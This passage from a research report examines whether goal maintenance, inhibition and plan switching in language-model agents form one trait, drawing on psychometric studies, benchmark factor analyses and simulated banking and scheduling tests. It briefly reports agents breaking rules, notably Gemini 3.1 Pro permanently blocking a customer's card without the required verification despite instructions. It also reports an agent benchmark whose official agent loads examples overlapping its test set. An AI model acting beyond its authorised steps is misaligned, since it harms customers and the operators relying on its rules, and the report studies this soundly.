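The remedy is to resample whole families. Hou and colleagues drew families at random, with replacement, and kept all the models in each family they drew. They recalculated the result for each of 5,000 such resamples and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Researchers should also leave out each family in turn. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports five factors in models' descriptions of their own behaviour. Most survived this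 check, but when OpenAI's four models were left out, the wordiness factor's similarity to the original was only 0.61, where 0.95 counts as equivalent.

Model families are not fully independent of each other. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites two studies in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answers more often than their error rates would predict. Researchers could treat families with unusually similar outputs as one family and check whether their result still holds.

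Even a study that included nearly every family of leading models would leave sampling error in the correlation, because people want to know whether a high score on maintenance will also be a warning sign in next year's models. For that purpose, today's families are a small sample of what developers might build. The correlation would have no sampling error if the question were only about the models studied.

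### Familiar tests, unfamiliar subjects

Many psychological tasks are hard because of human limits. A person struggles to remember a list of letters because the list disappears, but in most of Hou and colleagues' memory tasks the letters stay in the model's context. Tests of inhibition in people usually depend on time pressure, but the model has no deadline.

Researchers studying agents can restore a real demand on memory by letting the harness compact the history as it normally would. They should also record whether a rule was still in the context when the agent broke it, since the harness may have deleted the rule.

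A model can also score poorly because it misread the instructions, which is harder to spot. In n-back tasks, a model must say whether each letter matches the one n places earlier. An earlier study concluded from GPT-3.5's poor scores on these tasks that its working memory held about three items, much like a person's. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, had models name the earlier letter before judging the match, and the answers showed that the weaker models had misunderstood the task.

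Qwen 1.5 14B was supposed to do 2-back but nearly always compared each letter with the one just before it, which is 1-back. Gemma 2 27B began correctly but had drifted to 1-back by about halfway through the 24 letters. When Hu and Lewis planted more 1-back answers in its history, it became more likely to keep giving them. Llama 3.1 70B named the right letter 99% of the time on 2-back and, after seeing worked examples of easier versions, 72% of the time on 10-back.

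An accuracy score alone would rank all three models on working memory, even though Qwen misunderstood the task and Gemma's drift looks more like poor goal maintenance.

Hu and Lewis's study suggests several remedies: giving demonstrations, checking comprehension on short examples with immediate feedback, and recording what the model did when it answered incorrectly. Even with feedback, Qwen could not get two answers right in a row in ten attempts, so its score should not count as a measure of memory. Hou and colleagues required a minimum score on an easy version, which is a weaker check because a model can pass an easy Stroop test just by reading the words.

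### Memorised answers, perfect scores and shared formats

Psychologists have been publishing the classic tests for decades, so models may have seen the questions in training. Hou and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not test for it. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites evidence that changing only the names in arithmetic problems can shift a model's score. Agent benchmarks can leak too. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a finding that one of τ-bench's official agents loads examples that overlap with the benchmark's test set.

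Memorisation could easily look like a single trait. A developer who collects more training text probably collects more of every published test, so scores on all of them rise together. To check, researchers can write a program that generates new versions of the published tasks, then give models both sets. A model that does much better on the published tasks has probably memorised them.

Tests that are too easy can hide a real relationship between capacities. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 leading models 88 questions on executive functions. Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1 answered all of them correctly, and several other models scored about 99%. The battery also combined inhibition and task switching in one score, which could not show how the two are related.

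One remedy is to make the tasks harder. *Machine Psychophysics* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 108 models that can process images on ordinary conflict tasks and on "squared" versions with a second layer of conflict. In the squared Stroop task, the model has to choose the answer whose meaning matches the colour of the target word and ignore the colours of the answers themselves. GPT-4o handled the ordinary conflict but still had trouble with the squared version.

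Researchers can also adapt a test's difficulty to each model. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, used real results from a programming benchmark to simulate a test in which each agent's next task was matched to its estimated ability so far. After 25 tasks, the ability estimates correlated at 0.98 with those from the full benchmark of 500.

A test's format can also affect scores. Hou and colleagues asked models to bet one or two sweets on their answers, then reran the test with the bets labelled A and B, and swapped the labels. Of 51 models, 30 chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, so most of those models' bets reflected a preference for a letter rather than confidence. When Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the answers on a sexism questionnaire, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer only 19% of the time. Contreras measured the same tendencies with direct questions and with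 short scenarios, and the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated.

Suppose skill with multiple-choice questions accounts for 30% of the variance in every score, and the three capacities are otherwise independent. Tests of different capacities will then correlate at 0.3, and a factor analyst will find a common factor that is only skill with multiple choice. If each capacity is instead tested in its own format, differences between the formats will look like differences between the capacities. A good study would therefore test all three capacities in the same set of several formats.

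### Scores that mean different things in different models

Two models can have the same capacity and still get different scores for reasons that have nothing to do with chance. To allow for this, psychologists add an intercept to the factor model:

x_i = τ_i + λ_i·W + ε_i

Here W is the trait, λ_i is the loading, and τ_i is the expected score on test i for someone with an average level of the trait. A test has measurement invariance if these relations are the same in every group. *Position* (2025) also describes a weaker form, which requires only the loadings to match. That isn't enough for comparing average scores, for which *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) would also require equal intercepts (τ_i).

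Two developers' models can be equally good at inhibition but score differently on a test of it. If one developer trains its models to refuse refunds, they might score 10 points higher on a test in which refusing a refund is the right action. If those models also happen to be better at goal maintenance, maintenance and inhibition scores will rise together across developers even if the two capacities are unrelated. Menon and colleagues faced a similar problem with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which may have deferred to the user because of policy rather than weak inhibition.

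Tests designed for people can fail badly when used on models. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the factor loadings from models' answers differed substantially from human ones. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports the same problem in later work and suggests that tests made for models are more promising.

Scores on Contreras's questionnaire were highly consistent, but they correlated at only 0.09 on average with people's ratings of how the same models behaved. Jung and colleagues found that models' scores for sexism and racism correlated negatively with the bias in their reference letters and housing recommendations. A study of goal-directedness should therefore score agents' behavior rather than their descriptions of themselves.

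Researchers can check invariance between groups of models by fitting a factor model with separate loadings and intercepts for each group, then constraining them to be equal across groups and measuring how much worse the model fits. No single family has enough members for this, so the groups would have to be broad, such as models with and without reasoning. Researchers can also vary something that should affect the capacity. For example, a stronger temptation should lower inhibition scores in every family. If it raises them in some, the test is measuring something else in those families.

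### What counts as an individual

A researcher could treat either the model alone or the model with its harness as the individual. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on one programming benchmark in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a gap bigger than many improvements between models.

Bulut analysed 166 runs of another programming benchmark, but 93 of its 111 models appeared in only one harness, which made the effects of model and harness hard to separate. In the 35 runs where models and harnesses overlapped enough to separate the two effects, the model accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, the harness for 14%, and the particular combination for 5%. These estimates were imprecise, and the interval for the harness's share ran from 2% to 39%.

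*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) seems to contradict this, but in both studies models mattered several times as much as harnesses. It tested three models in three harnesses. The harness explained only 0.3% of the variance in success, and the model 2.7%. Both percentages were bound to be small because they are shares of the variance in individual successes and failures, 32% of which came from the tasks.

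Small samples can exaggerate the effect of the harness. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, GPT-4o's score fell from 67% to 40% between harnesses, but each score came from only 15 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 73% to 87% when the researchers reran the same set-up.

Adding tasks does not always help, however. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found that most agent benchmarks they studied in detail ranked fixed combinations of model and harness well, with reliabilities from 0.94 to 0.99, but ranked the models themselves with reliabilities from 0.15 to 0.84. Their formula for the reliability of a ranking of models is

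reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/t + V_MH/h + V_E/(t·h))

V_M is the variance between models, V_MT is how much models differ in which tasks suit them, V_MH is how much they differ in which harnesses suit them, and V_E is the remaining variance. There are t tasks and h harnesses. Suppose the four variances are 1, 1, 0.5 and 3.3. With one harness and 100 tasks, the reliability is 0.65, and infinitely many tasks would raise it only to 0.67. Using three harnesses with the same 100 tasks would raise it to 0.84.

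What should count as an individual depends on the purpose. A bank about to deploy an agent needs to know about that model in that harness. A study of whether goal-directedness is one trait in language models should treat each model as an individual and run every model in the same few harnesses. If it tests ten models in five harnesses, its sample size is ten, even though there are 50 combinations.

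Some researchers tell one model to play many personas and treat each persona as a separate test subject. If careful personas do better than reckless ones on all three capacities, testing a thousand of them will produce a strong common factor, but that factor will come from how the model plays carefulness. It cannot show whether the three capacities also vary together across models with different training.

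Repeated runs of a single agent are an even worse substitute. If the agent does a maintenance task and an inhibition task in separate conversations under fixed conditions, its first run on one task has no connection to its first run on the other. The scores will therefore not correlate across runs, even if the two capacities correlate perfectly across models.

People show a similar difference. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) tested 101 young adults on nine cognitive tasks on about 100 days each. The general factor was much less prominent in a person's day-to-day variation than in the differences between people. This may be because some influences on performance, such as motivation, change from day to day, while others, such as genes, differ only between people.

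Repeated runs still help measure each model more precisely. Contreras gave every question to every model 30 times, but weighted the answers so that the sample counted as 25 models.

### A study that could answer the question

A suitable study would have at least three agentic tasks for each capacity. The main gap is probably in inhibition, for which *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025) found no existing dataset. One possible set of nine tasks is:

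| Capacity | Bank | Software | Warehouse | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal maintenance | Sends a notice that a rule from 100 steps ago requires (message) | Rewrites a program without touching a protected file (tool calls) | Picks shipments within a weight limit given at the start (menu) | The harness repeats the rule just before the decision |
| Inhibition | Corrects a form that already contains the usual value, which is wrong here (tool calls) | Picks the project's unusual command over the familiar one (menu) | Writes a label in a local code that conflicts with the standard one (message) | No familiar answer competes with the right one |
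| Plan switching | Picks another source of records when the usual one goes out of date (menu) | Writes a new diagnosis after a test rules out the first (message) | Reroutes a robot when something blocks its path (tool calls) | The agent knows from the start that the usual plan won't work |

Each capacity appears once in each domain and once in each format, so that skill with menus, for instance, would not be mistaken for a capacity. None of the temptations comes from a person in authority, which avoids the problem with Gemini. A program should generate new versions of every task at several levels of difficulty.

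The controls separate ability from its use. An agent that fails both a task and its control probably lacks the ability, while one that fails only the task had the ability and did not use it. The analysis therefore measures a capacity as the part of the task score that the control score does not explain. This remainder is noisy, as difference scores are in people, but researchers can reduce the noise by running a model hundreds of times, which is impractical with people.

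Independent model families are harder to find. Suppose each task has a loading of 0.8 on its capacity, so the average of three tasks has a reliability of 0.84. If the estimated correlation between two capacities is 0.5, the 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.84 with 23 independent families and from 0.15 to 0.77 with 40. Both intervals would count against a single trait, but they are too wide to show whether the capacities are loosely or closely related. Cai and colleagues found 170 families among open models, but counted base models and their fine-tuned versions separately, and many of the smaller models would probably fail even the controls.

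Before collecting any data, the researchers should publish the statistical models they will compare and the rules for choosing between them. The candidates are one factor, three correlated factors, a common factor plus specific factors, and factors for domains or formats. With so few families, fit statistics would be a weak guide, so the researchers should rely more on prediction. They would fit each model to all the families but one, predict the missing family's score on each task from its other scores, and repeat this for every family. If the capacities are real, grouping the nine tasks by capacity should predict better than at least 95% of the 280 possible divisions into three groups of three.

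The researchers should also simulate the whole analysis in advance to see whether it can detect what they are looking for. Hou and colleagues simulated 100 data sets in which tasks grouped about as strongly as they do in people, and detected the grouping in 97 of them by comparing it with random groupings.

Any threshold for "one trait" is partly arbitrary, but a correlation of 0.8 is a reasonable choice. The possible results would then mean the following:

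- **One trait.** The intervals for all three correlations between capacities lie above 0.8, and grouping the tasks by capacity does not improve prediction.
- **Several capacities.** Tasks for the same capacity correlate reliably, grouping by capacity improves prediction, and at least one capacity has correlations with the other two whose intervals lie below 0.8. If those two still correlate above 0.8 with each other, there are two capacities rather than three.
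- **Neither.** Tasks for the same capacity correlate no better than tasks for different ones, and the correlations are weak throughout, or grouping by domain or format predicts better. Remembering a rule at a bank and remembering one in a warehouse would then be largely separate skills.

A conclusion should hold in every harness and with any one model family removed. If the interval for the correlation between two capacities includes 0.8, the result for that pair is inconclusive. By the same calculation, 40 families would give a conclusive result for a single pair only about 60% of the time if the true correlation were 0.5, and about 70% of the time if it were 1. Raising both figures to 80% would take about 60 families, and extra runs of the same models could not make up for having too few families.

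## Does a common factor remain once general capability is removed?

If goal-directedness is one trait, then among language models of equal general capability, those that keep to a goal better should also be better at resisting tempting actions and at dropping plans that have failed. A common factor among tests of goal maintenance, inhibition and plan switching would not be enough to show this. Larger and newer models do better at almost everything, so their scores on these tests will rise together for the same reason that their scores in chemistry and French do.

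The simplest way to check this is a partial correlation. If x and y are scores on two control tests and c is a measure of capability, the correlation between x and y among models with the same c is

r_xy·c = (r_xy − r_xc·r_yc) / √((1 − r_xc²)(1 − r_yc²))

Suppose two control tests correlate at 0.7. If each also correlates at 0.8 with capability, the correlation between them falls to 0.17 when capability is held constant. If each correlates at 0.5 with capability, it falls only to 0.6. So the same raw correlation can be due almost entirely to capability or mostly to something else.

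Choosing a measure of general capability (c) is harder than the calculation that removes it. A model's size, measured by its number of parameters (the values set by training), is only a rough guide to what it can do. A benchmark of long programming tasks is a better guide, but an agent needs control to do well on it, so holding the score constant removes part of what the researcher is looking for. Psychologists have the same problem when they adjust for speed.

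### One factor behind most benchmarks

As Zhu (2026) recounts in *One Capability or Many?*, a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on twelve tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and the general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark's loading on it was above 0.76.

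The number of factors a study finds depends partly on its rule for deciding how many to keep. In 2026, Maimon and colleagues used a lenient rule and kept eight factors from the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. But no study of a broad set of benchmarks seems to have found scores that are mostly unrelated.

Standard benchmarks mainly test knowledge, mathematics and programming, so a general factor among them is little evidence about control. But there is some evidence that control tests share this factor. Ten models took the card-sorting, spatial and pattern tests of Haznitrama and colleagues, and their average score on the three correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks. The benchmark average therefore leaves about a quarter of the variance in the control average unexplained, and some of that is noise.

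Zhu's own analysis is more relevant to agents because four of its twelve benchmarks imitate paid work or agentic tasks. These include a newer version of the τ-bench banking tasks and a set of command-line tasks. The analysis covers 96 configurations of leading models in July 2026. Each configuration is a model at one setting of reasoning effort, so one model can appear several times. The first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that varies most across configurations, accounted for 79% of the variance. The four work benchmarks correlated with academic tests almost as strongly as with one another, and they did not form a separate factor.

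Most developers no longer publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu controlled for release date instead. In a three-factor version of the analysis, this cut the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. A large part of the factor therefore reflects general progress over time, but among models released at the same time, one factor still accounts for more than half of the common variance.

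Zhu also tested whether one number per model is enough to predict the model's score on a held-out benchmark. Three factors predicted the work benchmarks slightly better than one, lowering the mean squared error by 0.037 on a scale where guessing the average gives an error of about 1. The linear methods, which predicted best, improved reliably with three factors, but methods based on decision trees did worse. The linear methods also improved on the academic benchmarks. So a single score seems to leave out some predictive information, but that information isn't specific to agentic work, and nothing in the analysis identifies it as control.

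### Removing size does not remove capability

Kearns had much more data, though on older open models. It covers 4,395 models and 19 sets of multiple-choice questions, ranging from formal logic to spotting sarcasm. The average correlation between scores on different sets was 0.64. After Kearns fitted a curve predicting each score from the model's size and subtracted the predictions, the average correlation fell only to 0.48.

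Capability alone can produce the remaining correlation of 0.48, so that figure does not establish a second general trait. Suppose every set of questions has a loading of 0.8 on a single capability, and that this capability correlates at 0.69 with model size, as the largest factor in Kearns's data did. Any two sets then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and each correlates at 0.8 × 0.69 = 0.55 with size. Controlling for size leaves a partial correlation of 0.48 between the two sets, the same figure Kearns found. A correlation remains in this one-trait example because size is an imperfect measure of capability, since two models of the same size can differ in the quality of their data and training.

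If a study controls only for model size, any common factor that remains may be just the part of general capability that size does not predict.

Kearns argues instead that the general factor in earlier studies was a proxy for model size, and calls it illusory. In an ordinary factor analysis of the 19 sets, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. Kearns then fitted a new statistical model in which the size of the language model influences the factors directly and scores rise along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. This produced three factors in place of the large one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance.

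The results don't support that reading very well, because Kearns added the S-shaped curve and size at the same time. The thesis also reports a version with the curve but without size, in which the three largest factors account for 41%, 37% and 14%, so almost all of the change came from the curve. The three factors also correlate with size at between 0.62 and 0.74. They may well correlate with each other, then, and a general factor could underlie them, much as a common factor underlies updating and shifting in people.

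Kearns does establish that the apparent dominance of one factor depends a good deal on how the scores are scaled. Scaling also matters for agent benchmarks, because a success rate already at 95% can hardly rise, however much the underlying capacity improves.

### Thirteen tasks from psychology

The tasks in CogBattery, the set that Hou and colleagues assembled, come from psychology, so they are a better place to look for a factor of control. The 54 open models ranged from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters. Hou and colleagues sorted the 13 tasks into five groups by their origin:

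| Group | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Working memory | Digit span, n-back, operation span |
| Cognitive control | Stroop, flanker, go/no-go (respond to one colour and hold back for another) |
| Episodic memory | Learning a word list, rejecting words that merely resemble the list, remembering who said what |
| Social reasoning | False beliefs, beliefs about other people's beliefs |
| Metacognition | Rating one's confidence, betting on one's answers |

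The first principal component accounted for 39% of the variance, about half its share in the benchmark studies, and correlated at 0.80 with log parameter count. When Hou and colleagues removed the effect of size from every task, its share fell to 27%. If every pair of tasks correlated equally, these shares would correspond to correlations of 0.34 before the adjustment and 0.21 after it. So something besides size weakly connects the tasks. As in Kearns's data, it could be capability that size doesn't predict.

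Parallel analysis kept two dimensions both before and after the effect of model size was removed. The second is hard to interpret because it contrasts n-back and the flanker task with betting and word-list learning, which no psychological theory would put together. It also changed a great deal when the researchers resampled model families, with its similarity to the original ranging from 0.42 to 0.995 (1 is a perfect match).

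Hou and colleagues then tested whether the five groups apply to language models. They left out one model family at a time and predicted its score on each task, first from its general level on the other 12 tasks alone, and then with its scores on other tasks in the same group added. If working memory were a real capacity in models, a family's digit span score should help predict its n-back score even when its general level is known. Adding the same-group scores reduced the prediction error by 3.0%, with an interval from −5.9% to 6.0%. The tasks can be divided into groups of the same sizes in 600,600 ways, and 14.6% of these did at least as well as the psychological grouping.

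The comparison with random groupings detected grouping as strong as that found in humans in nearly all of the researchers' 100 simulated data sets. The interval for the reduction in error is much less sensitive, since it excluded zero in only 26 of them. Hou and colleagues therefore have fairly good evidence against grouping that strong among these tasks, but little evidence about weaker grouping.

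Even the contrast with people is uncertain. Among 345 people who took five of the tasks, tasks from the same group correlated 0.16 more strongly than tasks from different groups. Among the models, the difference was −0.02. But the interval for the gap between people and models runs from −0.10 to 0.37, which includes zero. It is this wide mostly because there are so few independent model families.

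Two tests that measure the same capacity in people can be almost uncorrelated in language models. Digit span and n-back, both standard measures of working memory, correlated at 0.32 in people but at only 0.08 in the models. Measurement noise can't explain the low figure, because the models' scores on these five tasks had reliabilities of at least 0.97. In digit span, a model that can see the digits only has to copy them, whereas n-back requires it to find and compare the right letters.

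Model size also affected some control tasks more than others. In the Stroop task, conflict between word and colour raised error rates by 32 percentage points more in models than in people, but by only 4 points more in the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters. None of those nine responded in go/no-go when it should have held back. In 2-back, however, they said "match" to ordinary non-matching letters 35 points more often than people did, compared with 26 points for the whole sample. If this pattern held in a larger sample, it would mean that inhibition improves with size more than updating does. With only nine models, the intervals are too wide to be confident of this.

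These results give little support to the idea of a single trait of control, since nothing resembling a separate control factor appeared. They give little support to the bundle view either, which requires tasks for the same capacity to correlate. But CogBattery was not designed to answer this question. It includes no closed models, so the strongest systems are missing, and it has no agentic tasks. It also doesn't test plan switching, because all three tasks in the cognitive control group measure inhibition. Of the 54 models, 51 answered without reasoning first.

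### What benchmarks miss in a simulated bank

In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (October 2026), Guo, Xu and colleagues compared general capability with control in current agents. They collected 1,451 runs by 15 models from eight families, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the banking tasks of τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench. An AI annotator wrote a checklist of each task's goal, constraints and required actions, then judged every run against it without knowing which model had produced the run or whether the run had succeeded. The annotator scored each of seven "operations" as 0, 0.5 or 1 where the run allowed it to be judged, and these scores were averaged to give each model's scores out of 100.

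Each model also had seven scores from ordinary benchmarks, covering such things as knowledge, reasoning and finding information in long texts. Guo and colleagues used these to predict the operation scores of one family from the data on the others, and measured the accuracy as

Q² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of guessing the other families' average)

A perfect prediction gives 1, and a prediction no better than the average gives 0. A model's gap is the difference between its actual and predicted scores. To test whether gaps reflect something lasting about a model, the researchers split the tasks into two sets, calculated the gaps in each, and correlated the two rankings.

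| Operation | What the agent has to do | Q² from benchmarks | Agreement of gaps between task sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal Interpretation | Keep later decisions true to the user's goal and its constraints | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| State Tracking | Take in new information and use it correctly | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Planning | Put steps in an order that respects the rules | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Action Selection | Choose suitable and authorised actions | 0.44 | 0.55 |
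| Progress Monitoring | Know what is finished, pending, failed or blocked | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Recovery | Correct an error and keep to the correction | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Termination | Stop, continue or transfer the customer at the right time | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Benchmark scores predict performance on every operation to some extent, but they leave most of the variation between models unexplained. All three Claude models scored 5 to 8 points higher overall than their benchmarks predicted, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored nearly 14 points lower. The overall gaps between actual and predicted scores were fairly consistent across the two sets of tasks, with an agreement of 0.80.

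This is probably the best evidence so far that agents differ in something general beyond their benchmark scores, something close to what Everitt and colleagues mean by goal-directedness. But the benchmarks measure different abilities from the ones a bank's agent needs. A model trained heavily on customer-service dialogues would do better than its benchmark scores predict because it was better at the job, not because it tried harder. Everitt and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring performance on the subtasks of the task they were studying.

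In another set of runs, Guo and colleagues restored saved conversations and let three models continue from the same point. In one conversation, a customer had reported a stolen card. Gemini 3.1 Pro permanently blocked the card without the required verification in all three attempts, and did so again in all three when its instructions included a note to check the requirements first. GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 never made that mistake, although neither finished protecting the card in the single step they were given. Across 18 such tasks, Gemini repeatedly broke a rule in four, GLM in two and Fable in one.

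Adding the operation scores to the benchmarks improved predictions of success in the banking tasks. The average error was 8.5 points when guessing the average success rate, 6.9 with the benchmarks alone and 4.6 with both. Some of this improvement arises because the operation scores and the success rates come from the same runs. An agent that stops too early loses marks for Termination and usually fails the task as well.

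If weak operations cause failures, repairing one should sometimes make a failed run succeed. Guo and colleagues tested this in 38 saved cases from three models. They corrected or damaged one piece of text or one tool call and compared the result with a control edit that preserved the meaning. In 12 of 17 groups of cases, the edits had no effect on the average score. Correcting the name of a tool turned a failure into a success once, but not when the researchers repeated it. The operations may still matter, because a banking task offers many chances to fail and an agent that avoids one error can still make another. In some cases the researchers also edited only the text around a tool call, not the call itself.

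### Three scores, one factor and very little proof

Guo and colleagues published scores for all 15 models but did not run a factor analysis of the operations. The rough analysis below is this report's own. It uses Goal Interpretation as a measure of goal maintenance, Action Selection for inhibition, and Recovery for plan switching. All three matches are imperfect. For example, an agent can choose a forbidden action because it misread a policy rather than because it failed to inhibit the action, and it can recover from an error by fixing a typo, without changing its plan.

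| | Goal Interpretation and Action Selection | Goal Interpretation and Recovery | Action Selection and Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Reasoning score held constant | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gaps, after prediction from all seven benchmarks | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Published scores without the two lowest on Goal Interpretation | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

The reasoning score is a model's average accuracy on two sets of very hard exam questions. It correlates at only 0.41 with Goal Interpretation, 0.42 with Action Selection and 0.57 with Recovery, so holding it constant makes little difference. For Action Selection and Recovery, the sum is

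(0.61 − 0.42 × 0.57) / √((1 − 0.42²)(1 − 0.57²)) = 0.50

The gaps are a stricter test because they control for seven benchmarks instead of one, and the correlations between the gaps are about the same. At first glance, a common factor remains once general capability is removed.

The formula for three tests gives loadings of 1.00 for Goal Interpretation, 0.91 for Action Selection and 0.67 for Recovery. These loadings strongly support the single-trait view. The factor is practically identical to Goal Interpretation, the best available measure of goal maintenance, as Friedman and Miyake would expect from their work on people.

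But the loading of 1.00 is a warning sign. It is 1.002 before rounding, which makes this a Heywood case: with the reasoning score held constant, the factor would account for about 105% of the variance in Goal Interpretation. Such a small excess could easily be due to chance, but three tests are too few to check whether one factor is the right model.

The scores are also not independent measurements. The same annotator judged all three operations in the same runs, and the definitions overlap. If an agent issues a refund that the bank's rules forbid, it has broken the goal's constraints and chosen an unauthorised action, so one mistake lowers two scores. That alone could account for much of the correlation of 0.91. Another AI assistant gave a second opinion on the twelve runs that needed one, but no people independently labelled the runs to check how far the annotator's judgments on one operation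 influenced those on another.

The correlations with Recovery are less affected by shared definitions but are much less certain. If the eight families were the only independent cases, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.61 between the published Action Selection and Recovery scores would run from −0.16 to 0.92. The results also depend heavily on individual models. Without the three Claude models, that correlation falls to 0.38. Without Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlations between gaps fall from 0.86 to 0.78, from 0.62 to 0.45, and from 0.49 to 0.30.

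An agent gets a Recovery score only after making an error, so careful agents have fewer chances to show recovery, and the errors they do make may be harder to correct. This may be why the gaps in Recovery showed no agreement between the two sets of tasks. A score that depends so heavily on which tasks an agent gets is weak evidence of a lasting capacity to change plans.

All the runs took place in one simulated bank. A model trained on banking conversations would do better on all three operations there, but perhaps on none of them in a warehouse. The result is therefore compatible with either a single trait or three separate capacities that the same training improved. The raised correlations are weak evidence against the strongest form of the bundle view, in which the capacities are unrelated among models of equal ability, but shared labels could also explain the correlations.

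Benchmark scores for following precise instructions about the format of an answer correlated negatively with all seven operations, and at −0.75 with Recovery, even though this task might seem to need goal maintenance. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 had the lowest scores for format and the highest for Recovery. The correlation weakens to −0.42 without the Claude models, so much of it may come from how their developer trains them. Still, a general tendency to follow instructions should not produce a negative correlation.

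### Factors in how agents work

No published study appears to have fitted competing factor models to goal maintenance, inhibition and plan switching in agents. Two studies from 2026 come close, using different approaches.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) studies only planning. It compares statistical models of how language models answer eight kinds of planning question, and the best-fitting one has two abilities, operational reasoning and structural enumeration. Strength in one does not make up for weakness in the other, as with the bottlenecks in process overlap theory. Operational reasoning improved with model size and with step-by-step reasoning, while structural enumeration remained a bottleneck in every model family studied. If planning involves two abilities and only one improves with size, a single score for plan switching may also be too coarse. However,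 the test questions are about plans, and answering them does not require an agent to abandon a plan of its own.

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest factor analysis of agents' behaviour. It uses 27,803 published runs by 80 models in 50 harnesses. A language model labelled what the agent was doing at each step, such as planning, analysing or evaluating, and the researchers turned the labels into 211 measures, including how often one kind of step followed another. After adjusting for the task and the harness, they kept the 31 measures that were stable for each model, consistent across tasks and different between models.

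Two factors, planfulness and deliberation, accounted for 78% of the variance in these measures. Planful models write what they will do next at almost every step, while deliberate models use much of each step to analyse what they have just seen. Success correlated at 0.38 with planfulness and at 0.06 with deliberation. Newer models tended to be more planful but less deliberate.

Zhao and colleagues used varimax rotation, which forces factors to be uncorrelated, so their analysis could not have found that planfulness and deliberation go together. This result is therefore not evidence that control has two independent parts. The high percentage is also less impressive than it looks, because many of the 31 measures are different summaries of the same labels. For example, an agent that plans at most steps will automatically plan after evaluating and plan several times in a row.

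More importantly, the factors describe an agent's style of working, not how well it controls itself. An agent can announce a plan at every step and still follow the wrong one. GPT-5.1 was among the least planful of the 80 models, yet it was the only model in Menon and colleagues' stock-trading experiments to recover consistently from another agent's drift. Perhaps it planned in reasoning that the published runs leave out. Either way, how much an agent talks about its plans is a poor guide to whether it can keep a goal or abandon a failed plan.

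## Do the capacities change together when one model is altered?

Capacities that go together across language model agents may not change together when one model is altered, and may even change in opposite directions. Fast typists, for example, tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but anyone who speeds up makes more mistakes than usual. Similarly, even if models with good goal maintenance were usually good at inhibition and plan switching too, strengthening maintenance in one of them might leave its inhibition unchanged and make it slower to drop a failed plan.

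Only an intervention can show whether the capacities change together. If a researcher alters one capacity in a model and then measures all three, the model's size and developer stay the same, so they can't explain the result. But the change has to be specific to that capacity. An instruction to take care, for example, might improve all three simply because the model reasons for longer.

### When the working tools change without warning

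Ye Ziwei's *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* applies this approach to plan switching. An agent schedules a series of meetings over 90 turns. It has three groups of five tools for finding a free slot, which differ only in their names and descriptions, and only one group works at a time. Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. After turn 40, Ye splits the run into three copies with identical histories. In one copy A starts working again, in another C works for the first time, and in the third B keeps working, as a control. The first two copies each split into three again after turn 65, while the control stops there. Ye scores the agent at nine points, three after the first split and six after the second. Nothing warns the agent of a change, and a failed call returns only a failure message. The harness never compacts the history, so the agent can always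 look back at what worked.

Ye measures accuracy as the share of slot-finding calls that go to the working group in the period after each change, multiplied across periods. A run of the full 90 turns has three such periods:

Φ = s₁ × s₂ × s₃

An agent that calls the working group and one other group equally often has a share of 0.5 in each period, so its accuracy is 0.125. It could still complete every turn. A turn counts as complete if the agent calls at least one working tool and the necessary supporting tools, and takes no action the user didn't ask for, such as sending an email.

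Ye ran four main models 16 times each, then eight times each with an added instruction to switch after a failure.

| Model | Periods with one fixed routine | Turns completed when C takes over at turn 41 | Accuracy, without → with the instruction | Turns that miss the working group when it is C, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 87% | 0.14 → 0.86 | 18% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 66% | 0.38 → 0.74 | 36% → 0% |
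| MiMo-V2.5 | 66% | 60% | 0.13 → 0.15 | 34% → 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 66% | 39% | 0.25 → 0.32 | 61% → 52% |

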